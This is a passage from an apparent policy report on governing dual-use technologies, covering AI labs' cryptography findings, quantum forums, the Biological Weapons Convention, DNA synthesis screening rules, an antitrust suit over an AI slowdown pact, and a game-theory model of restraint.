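A separate set of unpublished discoveries concerned cryptography in use today. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that these led US officials to urge a faster switch to newer methods, though the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic and OpenAI had told the US government of weaknesses they had found. The National Security Agency then asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in contact with the agency, according to a New York Times story relayed in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), issued on 5 December, announced no pause. The companies had restricted access to the findings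 and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

No role for OQI, GESDA or the World Economic Forum's network had come to light by that date. Export controls, which are binding, played no visible part either. They generally exempt research that is already public, so they gave governments little authority over the four papers. The National Security Agency's intervention was reportedly a request, and the companies only partly complied.

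Expertise and access to the laboratories were what counted. NIST's standards are compulsory for US federal agencies, but companies around the world follow them voluntarily because they trust NIST's judgement. NIST therefore has authority well beyond its legal powers. The US government had also prepared for the switch to quantum-resistant cryptography. The German Marshall Fund (2026) records two executive orders from June 2026, one of which was meant to ease the federal government's move.

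The national response is limited because nobody can assume that a discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposes slowing the research for this reason, though she favours careful disclosure (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). An American agency can ask two American companies for restraint, but it has no such relationship with a laboratory in Hefei. The countries whose banks and hospitals use the same encryption had no recognised role in the discussions.

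### The forums' own case

Under its charter, OQI offers access, training and a neutral place to talk, and its founders never proposed that it should enforce rules. It has some results to report on access and training. Kammerlander lists 18 possible applications that teams have worked on, including the search for new antibiotics and the detection of water leaks, as well as training events in 2025 and 2026 in countries such as Ghana, Kenya, the Philippines and Uruguay. These are measures of activity and do not establish that anyone in Ghana now has better access to a quantum computer than before. Better access would be the right standard for judging a programme of this kind, and the power to punish would not help OQI meet it.

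A shared vocabulary also has practical value, because two governments that define a working qubit differently cannot compare their export thresholds, let alone negotiate over them. In an article in *G7 France* (2026), Tim Smith, who leads OQI, recommends starting with terminology, technical standards and benchmarks. He argues that quantum technology is too immature and changes too fast for a formal global framework to be useful at present. He would rather see countries align their export controls, investment screening and supply-chain security, an approach that leaves preparatory work to the forum and rule-making to governments.

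The argument is a good defence against the charge that OQI has no power to enforce anything. It is less convincing on OQI's fourth aim, to help shape future governance, because diplomats who participate do not yet influence what their governments do. According to Digital Watch's *Human Rights-Centered Global Governance of Quantum Technologies* (2025), Chris Buckridge raised the difficulty at a UNESCO session in July 2025 when he asked how anyone would persuade countries that have the technology to share it with those that do not. Pieter Vermaas, a philosopher of technology at Delft, wanted to go beyond dialogue and create international quantum research centres. A shared centre would give poorer countries machines to work on, but its members would still need licences to import any listed equipment, so the export-control states would keep some influence over the centre.

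The cryptography episode suggests that the forum could take on the more modest job of helping countries replace their encryption. Many have no equivalent of NIST and will need this help, and Smith already counts preparation for post-quantum cryptography among the gaps to close. A forum that trains officials from 40 missions could provide it without seeing any secret findings. The forum should not be faulted for failing to start this work in a few days in December.

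*Why Quantum Governance Needs More Than a Common Vision at Évian*, an article from the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposes something stronger than a forum but weaker than a treaty. The G7 countries would give the quantum technologies working group they set up in 2025 specific products to deliver, including a common timetable for post-quantum cryptography and a guide to dual-use controls. Each product would have a deadline and a responsible institution, which would have to report to the leaders at their 2027 summit. The working group still could not require anyone to change their encryption, but a government that missed the timetable would have to explain why to the other six.

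## Biotechnology: a weapons ban without inspectors and voluntary DNA screening

Unlike quantum technology, biotechnology has a treaty against its worst use, and almost every state has joined it. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids governments to make weapons from living things, but it has no rule on what a company should do when an unknown customer orders the DNA of a dangerous virus. Companies, foundations and standards bodies have written voluntary rules for such orders, and governments have only recently started to make some of them compulsory.

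### What the convention forbids

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. Its parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. The ban also covers weapons and equipment designed to deliver them, and parties may not help anyone else obtain any of these. Article I does not mention use, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited, but the parties agreed in 1996 that the convention bans it too.

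Whether an activity is lawful depends on its purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The ban's wording remains useful because it covers organisms that nobody had imagined in 1972.

Each party must also take the measures needed to prevent such activity on its own territory. The convention lets each state choose those measures, and Security Council Resolution 1540 is not much more specific, so it would be hard to show that a government had broken either one merely by letting companies sell DNA without asking who was buying it.

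### Why it has no inspectors

A ban that depends on purpose is hard to police. An inspector looking at a fermentation tank cannot tell whether it will be used to make a vaccine or a weapon. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the total with the plant's records, but a biologist can grow a large stock of bacteria from one vial and destroy it within hours.

The negotiators of the early 1970s did not try very hard to solve this problem. The United States had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969 and thought they had little military value, while the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory. The negotiators settled for a right to complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union then ran a huge secret weapons programme, partly inside a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, and President Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged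 the programme in 1992. When Russia used the complaint procedure in 2022, over American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, only China voted with it for an investigation.

In 1995 the parties began negotiating a protocol to verify that states were keeping their promises. The chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, proposed a complete draft in spring 2001. It would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories and accept visits to them, and it would have created an organisation to investigate suspected breaches.

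The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001. American officials argued that the visits would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories without catching a determined cheat. Because the talks worked by consensus, this refusal ended them. On the last day of a review conference that December, the United States proposed disbanding the negotiating group. Delegates could not agree on a final text, so they adjourned for a year.

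The American objection had some merit, since biology is widely used in the civilian economy and inspectors would have seen a great deal of legitimate work. Supporters of the protocol thought that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier and more expensive, but nobody has been able to test this. Another obstacle was that several developing countries wanted the protocol to restrain the Australia Group's export controls, and the group's members refused.

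### The working group and the 2027 review

A working group has spent four years on proposals to strengthen the convention. It covers seven areas, including compliance and verification, scientific developments and help for poorer countries, and is due to report to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), only five days of negotiation remained after the August session. Delegates had made progress on a mechanism for reviewing science and technology, including how often it would report. They were still deeply divided over transfer controls, much as they had been in 2001. Some states wanted easier access to materials and know-how, while others defended their right to refuse exports.

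When the group met again in Geneva on 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told it in a video message that the convention still had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that he thought advances in AI and biotechnology had made both gaps more dangerous. The review is more likely to produce a science body than a verification system. Such a body could warn governments about new risks sooner, but it could not inspect laboratories.

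DNA synthesis has come up at the convention's meetings for years. Wheeler et al. list a 2009 background document, a 2012 presentation and a 2018 US working paper that all referred to the industry's screening rules. The parties have not made those rules a common obligation.

### How a company screens an order

A DNA order specifies a sequence of nucleotides, the four chemical letters of the genetic code. Before making the DNA, a company that screens orders decides whether the sequence could be dangerous and whether the customer should have it.

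Wheeler and colleagues helped build a free program for the first task, called the Common Mechanism. It compares the order with a database of genes known to contribute to disease or poisoning, using statistical models that also detect variants of those genes. It then searches public databases for the organism whose DNA or proteins most closely match the order and checks whether that organism is on an international control list. If the match is a listed bacterium, the program also looks for genes with a known harmless function, because even the plague bacterium needs ordinary genes to stay alive.

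The program flags anything from a listed virus or toxin, and any gene that helps another listed organism cause disease. If a gene's function is unknown, the company decides how far to investigate.

Flagged orders often come from people with good reasons, such as vaccine researchers. Under the main industry protocol, a human expert reviews each order and accepts it, accepts it subject to further checks on the customer, or rejects it.

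The checks on customers depend more on judgement. In *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026) found that guidance from 2024 and 2025 agreed on five practices. Companies should confirm every customer's identity and apply stricter checks to anyone ordering a "sequence of concern", the usual term for potentially dangerous DNA. For those orders, they should establish that the customer is a legitimate researcher with a legitimate planned use. They should also find out whether a reseller or other third party will pass the DNA on. The agreement is weaker in practice because it remains unclear how much checking is enough. A new company with two employees and no publications is much harder to verify than a university department. US guidance from 2010 suggested that such customers supply references.

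### The industry consortium of 2009

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the industry's rules to the years after scientists built a working poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002. Companies wanted to prevent both misuse and bad laws. A 2004 US law had defined the smallpox virus so broadly that it arguably included the virus used in the vaccine, and firms feared that filling an ordinary order could be a serious crime.

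Seven companies formed a consortium in 2006 and agreed with the FBI on how to report suspicious orders. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. A second group, founded by five German firms, drafted a code of conduct under which experts would examine doubtful matches by hand. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a fully automatic check against a preselected list of worrying sequences, which they would keep updating. This check would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough. *Nature* described the result as a "standards war". The two firms withdrew the proposal by September, after criticism.

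On 19 November 2009 they joined Blue Heron Biotech, GenScript and IDT in announcing the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its protocol restored human review and required members to check customers' names against national lists, ask buyers of controlled sequences about their intended use, and keep records for eight years. The episode is mildly encouraging for self-regulation, since criticism alone defeated a cheaper and weaker standard. But the industry was small then, and its leading firms could watch one another.

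According to Wheeler and colleagues, the consortium's members include Chinese companies and now account for most of the world market. As of 2024, the consortium had no full-time employees and no funding to maintain its pathogen database.

### What ISO 20688-2 adds

In 2024 ISO published ISO 20688-2, the first globally negotiated technical standard for screening DNA orders. Most of it concerns ordinary product quality, such as purity. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal analysis from April 2026, notes that the standard also requires producers to manage biological risks and says they "should make use of a DNA sequence screening mechanism". ISO's drafting rules use "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements, so the standard recommends screening but does not require it.

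No country has to adopt the standard, but it gives small companies in countries without guidance something definite to follow, and it gives lawmakers a text to refer to. Customers could also make compliance a condition of purchase, which would create a contractual duty without legislation.

### IBBIS and its tools

In 2020, a working group convened by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit organisation, and the World Economic Forum proposed the Common Mechanism program and an international body to look after it. NTI then brought together experts from Africa, Asia, Europe and North America to guide the design. That body, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), began work in Geneva in February 2024. Its first executive director, Piers Millett, had been deputy head of the small UN unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention.

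IBBIS depends on donors, which makes it less secure than a treaty organisation, but it could start work without waiting for states to agree. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) explains that IBBIS was based in Switzerland to avoid appearing aligned with any one country's system. Earlier American screening tools had come out of defence and intelligence programmes, and foreign companies had trouble obtaining or trusting them.

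A company can run the Common Mechanism on its own computers, so it never has to show a customer's sequences to an outsider. Besides the software, IBBIS has developed standard forms for checking customers, and it runs a consortium on screening standards. It has also run pilot tests with SecureDNA, which offers a rival free screening tool, that let companies try their systems on sample sequences.

IBBIS also maps the world's DNA suppliers. Public information shows screening at only 69 of the more than 700 it knows of. The true number is probably higher, because a company may screen without advertising it. The count also probably understates the share of orders screened, because large firms that screen fill far more orders than small ones that do not. Researchers IBBIS interviewed in 15 African countries reported little or no screening by their suppliers, largely because few of those countries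 have clear rules. The cause seems to be a lack of policy and money more than opposition to screening.

People with a stake in screening produce much of the research on it. IBBIS staff co-wrote several of these papers, including the one by Zakaria and colleagues, which also has a co-author at SecureDNA. Their stake makes it unsurprising that they recommend more screening, but it is not a reason to reject their figures.

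### Why careful companies can lose business

A firm that screens DNA orders pays for software and expert reviewers, and screening delays some orders. A competitor that doesn't screen can charge less and deliver faster. Beal and Alexanian (2025) add in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* that there is no agreed way to check whether a company's screening works. A careless firm can therefore claim to screen and attract the same customers as a careful one.

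The cost pressure of screening has grown with the industry. The price per nucleotide has fallen and the number of orders has risen, but an hour of an expert's time costs as much as before. Free software removes only part of the cost, because someone still has to investigate flagged orders and call the customer.

In an audit cited by Zakaria and colleagues, investigators acting for a fictitious organisation sent 38 suppliers orders that should have raised concern, and 36 of the suppliers shipped them. Twelve of the 13 consortium members in the sample did so, compared with 24 of the 25 other companies, so membership made almost no difference in this test. One audit of this kind cannot measure how many simpler attempts the protocol deters, so it does not show that the protocol is worthless. But it is strong evidence against treating membership as proof that a company's screening works.

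### Beal and Alexanian's plan for enforceable standards

Beal, an engineer at the defence contractor RTX BBN, and Alexanian, who works at IBBIS, think government-mandated screening, enforced by fines, would go badly without an agreed definition of a dangerous sequence. A cautious company would lose customers who considered their orders harmless, and a more relaxed one could be fined if an official later disagreed with its judgement. Even responsible firms would then have reason to oppose enforcement.

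For about 20 years, companies have asked governments for a detailed list of dangerous sequences. When Beal and Alexanian wrote, they knew of no effort to build one in the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU. They propose that industry write the definition first through the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a group they lead, with scientists and officials taking part.

The group sorts sequences into those everyone agrees are harmless, those everyone agrees are potentially dangerous, and those in dispute. Regulators would test companies only on the agreed sequences. A company that handled those correctly would be safe from penalties and could use its own judgement on the disputed ones. As knowledge improved, experts could move a sequence out of the disputed category, or put one into it temporarily while companies adjusted to a change.

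In an earlier exercise, a working group of the gene synthesis consortium agreed on 76.4% of the sequences it considered. Members disagreed about 5.1%, and too little was known scientifically about the remaining 18.5% or so. In *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern*, Alexanian, Beal and colleagues (2026) ran four screening systems on 1.1 million test sequences and found that all four already agreed on more than 80%.

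These figures support the claim that regulators need not wait for complete agreement. They are weaker evidence that the answers the four systems agree on are correct, because the systems draw on the same control lists and may miss the same sequences. The percentages also come from test collections, and ordinary orders may contain a very different mix of sequences.

Beal and Alexanian expect companies to adopt the standard in stages. About two dozen organisations already take part in the consortium. Others would follow once an independent certificate helped them win customers, much as an environmental rating can attract tenants to a building. Most of the industry would then favour a legal requirement, because it would burden only their less careful competitors. Governments would then have to fine the last holdouts or cancel their licences. A blog post about the paper, also titled *Creating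 Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2026), reports that the consortium released its first standards by September 2025, for viruses with pandemic potential and regulated toxins. Voluntary third-party testing became available the next month.

The plan has two weak points. Companies that write their own standard have an interest in classing sequences as harmless, though Beal and Alexanian partly welcome this as a counterweight to security officials who would restrict too much. The standard also covers only sequences, whereas the audit concerned a customer that should not have received its orders, and rules for judging customers are less developed.

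### What governments have required since 2024

Wheeler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no country legally required companies to screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Some countries have narrower requirements. More than 50 have export controls that in effect oblige a company to recognise certain sequences before shipping them abroad, and France began requiring licences for specific bacterial genes in 2023.

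The United States has gone furthest since then, though only through conditions on research funding. A framework issued in April 2024 told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that declared that they screened orders. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* records that the first stage of the 2024 framework was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

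The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, about 15 months late. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with NIST-verified software, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will write the screening standards and test whether suppliers meet them, so suppliers' own statements of compliance will no longer be enough.

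A researcher who breaches the policy can lose their grant and be ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories and companies. *A risk-based framework* puts their share of American research on human pathogens at about 25%. A supplier that sells only to them gains nothing by screening and saves money by not doing it, so the policy reduces undercutting without ending it. A later administration could also withdraw the policy, and NIST's duties depend on funding that Congress may not provide. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on a story in *Science*, quotes specialists who broadly welcome the policy but share some of these doubts. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules do not cover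 benchtop machines already in use.

Only Congress can require screening across the whole American market. A Senate bill from the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar would do so, and the House has its own bill, but neither had passed by mid-November. Major synthesis companies support such legislation, which is consistent with the argument about undercutting. In June, researchers, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

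The Biotech Act that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 is broader. It would oblige every business selling or making synthetic DNA in the EU to screen, whoever the customer was. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that national authorities would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of annual global revenue. They expect adoption in 2027. In June 2026, EU ministers agreed on a directive on genetically modified micro-organisms and the processing of organs, according to the Cypriot news agency ΚΥΠΕ's *Το Συμβούλιο ΕΕ υιοθέτησε διαπραγματευτική θέση για Οδηγία Ευρωπαϊκής Πράξης για Βιοτεχνολογία*. Euronews' report of that agreement, *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026), may suggest faster progress than there has been.

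The United Kingdom published screening guidance in October 2024, but compliance was still voluntary in June 2026, according to Zakaria and colleagues. A New Zealand bill would make screening compulsory, but it has stalled over unrelated provisions on genetically modified organisms. China had no national guidance when Mehta and Hopkins surveyed the field in early 2026, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the industry consortium and say they screen.

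| Place | Instrument | Status | Who must comply | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National screening policy | Issued November 2026, full effect October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science money and their suppliers | Loss of funding, exclusion for up to five years |
| United States | Senate and House bills | Not passed by mid-November 2026 | Suppliers generally, under the Senate bill | Would depend on the final text |
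| European Union | Biotech Act | Proposal, adoption expected in 2027 | All suppliers and manufacturers in the EU | Fines of up to 5% of global revenue |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance | Published October 2024 | Nobody; voluntary | None |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Stalled | Suppliers | Offences for non-compliance |
| China | No national guidance found in early 2026 | – | – | – |

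American officials borrowed from the industry's voluntary rules, which in turn drew on federal guidance. The government acknowledged that it developed its 2010 guidance in the context of existing industry protocols. The consortium then wrote its 2017 protocol partly to help members follow that guidance. The protocol limited sales of dangerous sequences to "bona fide" institutions, and the government adopted that phrase in its revised guidance of 2023. The first industry protocol and the newest federal policy both contain the rule that records be kept for eight years, though in 2010 officials justified it by the time limit for prosecuting a related crime.

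The new policy leaves the future of the consortium's work unclear. NIST built its existing test sequences with the industry, but the policy makes the agency responsible for deciding which sequences are of concern. It could adopt the definition that Beal and Alexanian's group has prepared, or start again with whatever funding it has. There is less evidence that the EU proposal borrowed from the voluntary guidance. Both combine screening, reports of suspicious orders and controls on benchtop machines in much the same way, but the similarities may exist only because both address the same problem.

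Mehta and Hopkins hope that American rules will spread through trade. The United States buys 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to screen orders. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that domestic regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. That estimate assumes rules for the whole American market, so the November 2026 policy will cover a smaller share of orders. Suppliers could also screen their American orders but not the rest.

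### WHO guidance and the scientific journals

DNA suppliers control access to material, but dangerous knowledge can also spread through published research. In 2022, the World Health Organization (WHO) issued a framework for the responsible use of the life sciences, which advises governments, research institutions, funders and publishers on laboratory safety, security and dual-use research. WHO is a treaty organisation whose member states can adopt binding health regulations, but for dual-use research it has relied on guidance, which a government or journal may ignore.

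On 30 September 2025, WHO brought together major journal publishers, editors and a publisher of preprints (papers released before peer review). The meeting report, *Governance of dual-use research*, describes the checks that journals already use: authors may have to declare possible risks, specialists review worrying papers, and editors pass difficult cases to someone more senior. The participants found that journals define dual-use research differently and that many researchers know little about it. They called for more consistent assessments, better training and more careful handling of sensitive data and computer code.

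These are sensible recommendations, but they apply after the experiment is over, when several people already know the result. Journals also need enough detail in a paper for other scientists to repeat the work, and that may be the detail a security reviewer wants to remove. The report identifies other routes to publication as a weakness, since a dangerous paper that one editor refuses can still appear online or in a less careful journal. DNA screening has a similar gap, because a customer turned away by one supplier can order from a competitor.

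## Why convening bodies remain advisory

An organisation can have authority without a treaty, as NIST does in encryption. Governments and companies also listen to many convening platforms but rarely give them the power to impose obligations.

### Delegated, expert and moral authority

In *Rules for the World*, Barnett and Finnemore (2004) treat international organisations as bureaucracies that exercise power by making rules, and they trace that power to several kinds of authority. They reject the view that these organisations are little more than instruments of the states that founded them.

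Delegated authority comes from states that assign an organisation a task. OPCW inspectors may enter a chemical plant because the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to let them in. Expert authority comes from specialised knowledge, such as the International Monetary Fund's knowledge of economics. Moral authority comes from standing for a principle that people respect, as the UN refugee agency does on behalf of refugees.

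Most convening platforms have some expert or moral authority and very little delegated authority. The difference matters most when a government disagrees. It can ignore an expert panel that it thinks has misread the evidence, but it must admit OPCW inspectors even if it thinks the inspection is pointless. Even delegated authority covers only the assigned task. The Secretary-General asked the High-level Advisory Body on AI for reports and recommendations, and it had no authority to do anything more.

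Advisory bodies can still influence what governments discuss. Barnett and Finnemore argue that international organisations have an impact more through how they define problems and set agendas than through their expert knowledge. For example, GESDA presented quantum computing as a tool for the UN's development goals, which may have given diplomats from countries without a quantum industry a reason to attend its meetings.

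### Working through others

A weak body can also rely on organisations that have more leverage. Abbott, Genschel, Snidal and Zangl call this orchestration in *International Organizations as Orchestrators* (2015). An international organisation gives information, money or public recognition to an intermediary that shares its goal, and the intermediary then tries to influence those whose conduct the organisation wants to change. The intermediary takes part voluntarily, so the organisation cannot give it instructions or take its powers away, as it could under delegation.

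WHO met with journal publishers and editors in September 2025. WHO cannot order a virologist to leave a dangerous method out of a paper, but a journal can refuse to publish the paper, and publication matters a great deal to a scientist's career.

Orchestration, in which a convening body works through intermediaries, succeeds only if those intermediaries roughly share its goals and have something to withhold. Journals can withhold publication, and research funders can withhold grants. For advanced AI, the obvious candidates are investors, insurers, cloud providers and large customers, but many of them profit when AI companies move quickly. If they will not act against their own revenue, a convening body has no intermediary to work through.

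### Consent and security

Six obstacles help explain why convening platforms do not get stronger powers. The most basic is that states are bound only by rules they consent to, so no government has a legal duty to follow a rule written by a foundation in Geneva, however good the rule is.

The World Anti-Doping Agency is probably the best counterexample, because it too is a private foundation under Swiss law. Its code binds athletes through the rules of their sports, and an athlete who refuses a drug test can lose the right to compete. Governments could not easily become parties to a private organisation's code, so binding them took a treaty, a UNESCO convention adopted in 2005 that commits its parties to the code's principles. The agency could bind athletes without a treaty because sports bodies control access to competitions that athletes badly want to enter. No quantum or AI forum controls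 anything comparable, and the right to use a logo is a much weaker incentive.

States also guard their control over technologies tied to security. Kavanagh wrote in *New Tech, New Threats, and New Governance Challenges* (2019) that most countries increasingly saw emerging technologies as central to national security, and that competition between the leading powers was fragmenting regulation and creating a "trust deficit". Lamont argues in *Got trust?* (2023) that governments cooperate on sensitive research mainly with countries they trust. One example is AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Such partnerships leave out the rivals whose restraint would matter most.

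States have nonetheless accepted inspectors for nuclear material and chemical weapons, and few things matter more to security than those. A government will give up some control if it cares more about limiting its rivals than about keeping its own freedom. The nuclear bargain was easier in one respect, however, because the five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons and did not have to accept the full inspections they wanted for everyone else. In AI, the United States and China would both have to limit a technology from which they expect large economic gains. Security rivalry makes delegation much harder for states to accept, but the nuclear and chemical cases are good evidence that they will sometimes accept it.

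### Consensus, money and speed

Broad membership and consensus tend to weaken a text, because every participant can block whatever it dislikes. Kavanagh describes this effect in UN talks on cyber operations. A group of government experts agreed on voluntary norms in 2015, including one against damaging other states' critical infrastructure. Another group, which the UN set up in 2016, failed to agree on a report, mainly because its members disagreed about international law and the group's future work. In December 2018 a General Assembly committee responded by creating two parallel processes, a new group of 25 states and a working group open to every UN member.

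Both processes reached consensus in 2021, so a large membership does not always produce deadlock. But they mostly confirmed and explained the voluntary norms of 2015, as one would expect if requiring consensus weakens a text.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a stronger counterexample. The Conference on Disarmament, which then had about 40 member states and worked by consensus, negotiated a detailed treaty with intrusive inspections, and almost every country has since joined. It probably helped that a limited group did the drafting, and that the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed to destroy most of their own chemical weapons. A consensus rule obstructs agreement most when a powerful state wants to use its veto.

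Funders and hosts can limit a body's mandate too. A forum that depends on sponsorship has good reason to avoid proposals that would hurt a sponsor's business, and a host such as CERN cannot pass on regulatory powers it lacks. Kavanagh listed industry's role in funding and sitting on oversight bodies among the questions that still needed an agreed ethical answer.

Industry funding does not necessarily weaken a regulator. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority gets its funding from fees paid by the firms it supervises, yet it regularly fines them. The firms cannot refuse to pay, and Parliament gave the authority its powers. Dependence is a much bigger problem when the funder can withdraw. Treaty organisations also face this problem. WHO relies heavily on voluntary contributions, many of which donors reserve for particular programmes.

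Another worry is that rules fixed early may not suit a fast-moving technology. According to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, AI models took only four years to go from barely being able to program to writing most of the leading AI companies' software. The Council of Europe's AI convention is still not in force six years after its feasibility study of December 2020.

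Early rules cause the most trouble when they are precise and hard to amend. The Biological Weapons Convention has remained applicable because it defines what it bans by purpose rather than by a list of organisms. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its parties tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers. If they cannot reach consensus, they can do so by a qualified majority vote, and the new limits bind even the states that voted against them, since those states consented to the procedure when they joined. The speed of AI development is therefore a good reason to keep technical thresholds out of a treaty's main text, but it is a weak argument against having a treaty.

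### The antitrust suit against AI companies

The sixth obstacle is competition law, which rival companies may break by agreeing privately to hold back, even if their motive is safety. In September 2026, a group of consumers sued four AI developers on this ground.

The dispute began with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed a three-step plan. First, each leading AI company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, but Amodei acknowledged that parts of the second were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated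 antitrust laws* (2026) quotes his request for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

Leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed the proposals on 12 September, the day the essay appeared. Two days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption, and the next day its policy chief confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

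On 18 September four subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial. Stan notes that the plaintiffs rely entirely on executives' public statements and press reports, and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs present the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

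*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to what they call "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down on its own. However, they also cite a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If those employees are right, the plaintiffs would allow only the form of restraint that companies find hardest to sustain.

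A complaint does not establish that anyone broke the law, and no ruling was known by early December. Many specialists also think existing law leaves enough room for cooperation on safety. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of a panel of antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would help. Several recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also finds that companies can do more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

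Others doubt the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), meaning that established firms want to keep competitors out. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has expressed similar scepticism (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

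The argument that existing law is flexible enough is more convincing for shared research and testing than for a slowdown. One of the Chamber's experts pointed to *National Society of Professional Engineers*, a 1978 Supreme Court case. The society had banned its members from competitive bidding and defended the ban by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected safety as a justification for suppressing competition. On that reasoning, AI companies could probably publish a common test for dangerous capabilities, but would take a serious risk by promising one another to train new models more slowly.

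Legislation would avoid most of this antitrust risk, because a company that slows down to obey a statute is not colluding with its competitors. Competition law therefore hinders private pacts much more than it hinders government rules. Another of the Chamber's experts preferred regulation, arguing that the major developers had already shown that their incentives do not protect the public.

### Why a promise of restraint needs a penalty

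Even without these obstacles, parties would find it hard to keep a promise of restraint. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, must each decide whether to hold back a risky project. To use illustrative numbers, holding back costs a developer 3 in lost business but makes both developers safer, which is worth 2 to each.

| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
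| **A goes ahead** | A gets 2, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If A and B both hold back, each gains 2 from its own restraint and 2 from the other's but loses 3, for a net gain of 1. If only A holds back, A gains 2 and loses 3, for a net loss of 1, while B gains 2 and loses nothing.

Suppose two states, A and B, are each deciding whether to go ahead with a dual-use technology or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 1. If both go ahead, each gets 0. If only one goes ahead, it gets 2 and the other gets −1. Each state gains 1 by going ahead, whatever the other does, so both go ahead and get 0, although both would prefer the 1 they would get from mutual restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A convening body can explain to the two states that they would be better off if both held back, but it cannot reduce what each gains by going ahead.

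A penalty can. Suppose an inspector detects a breach with probability *p*, and a developer caught in breach loses *s*. Going ahead now costs *p* × *s* on average. If B holds back, A gets 1 from holding back and 2 − *ps* from going ahead. If B goes ahead, A gets −1 from holding back and −*ps* from going ahead. In both cases A does better to hold back only if

*p* × *s* > 1.

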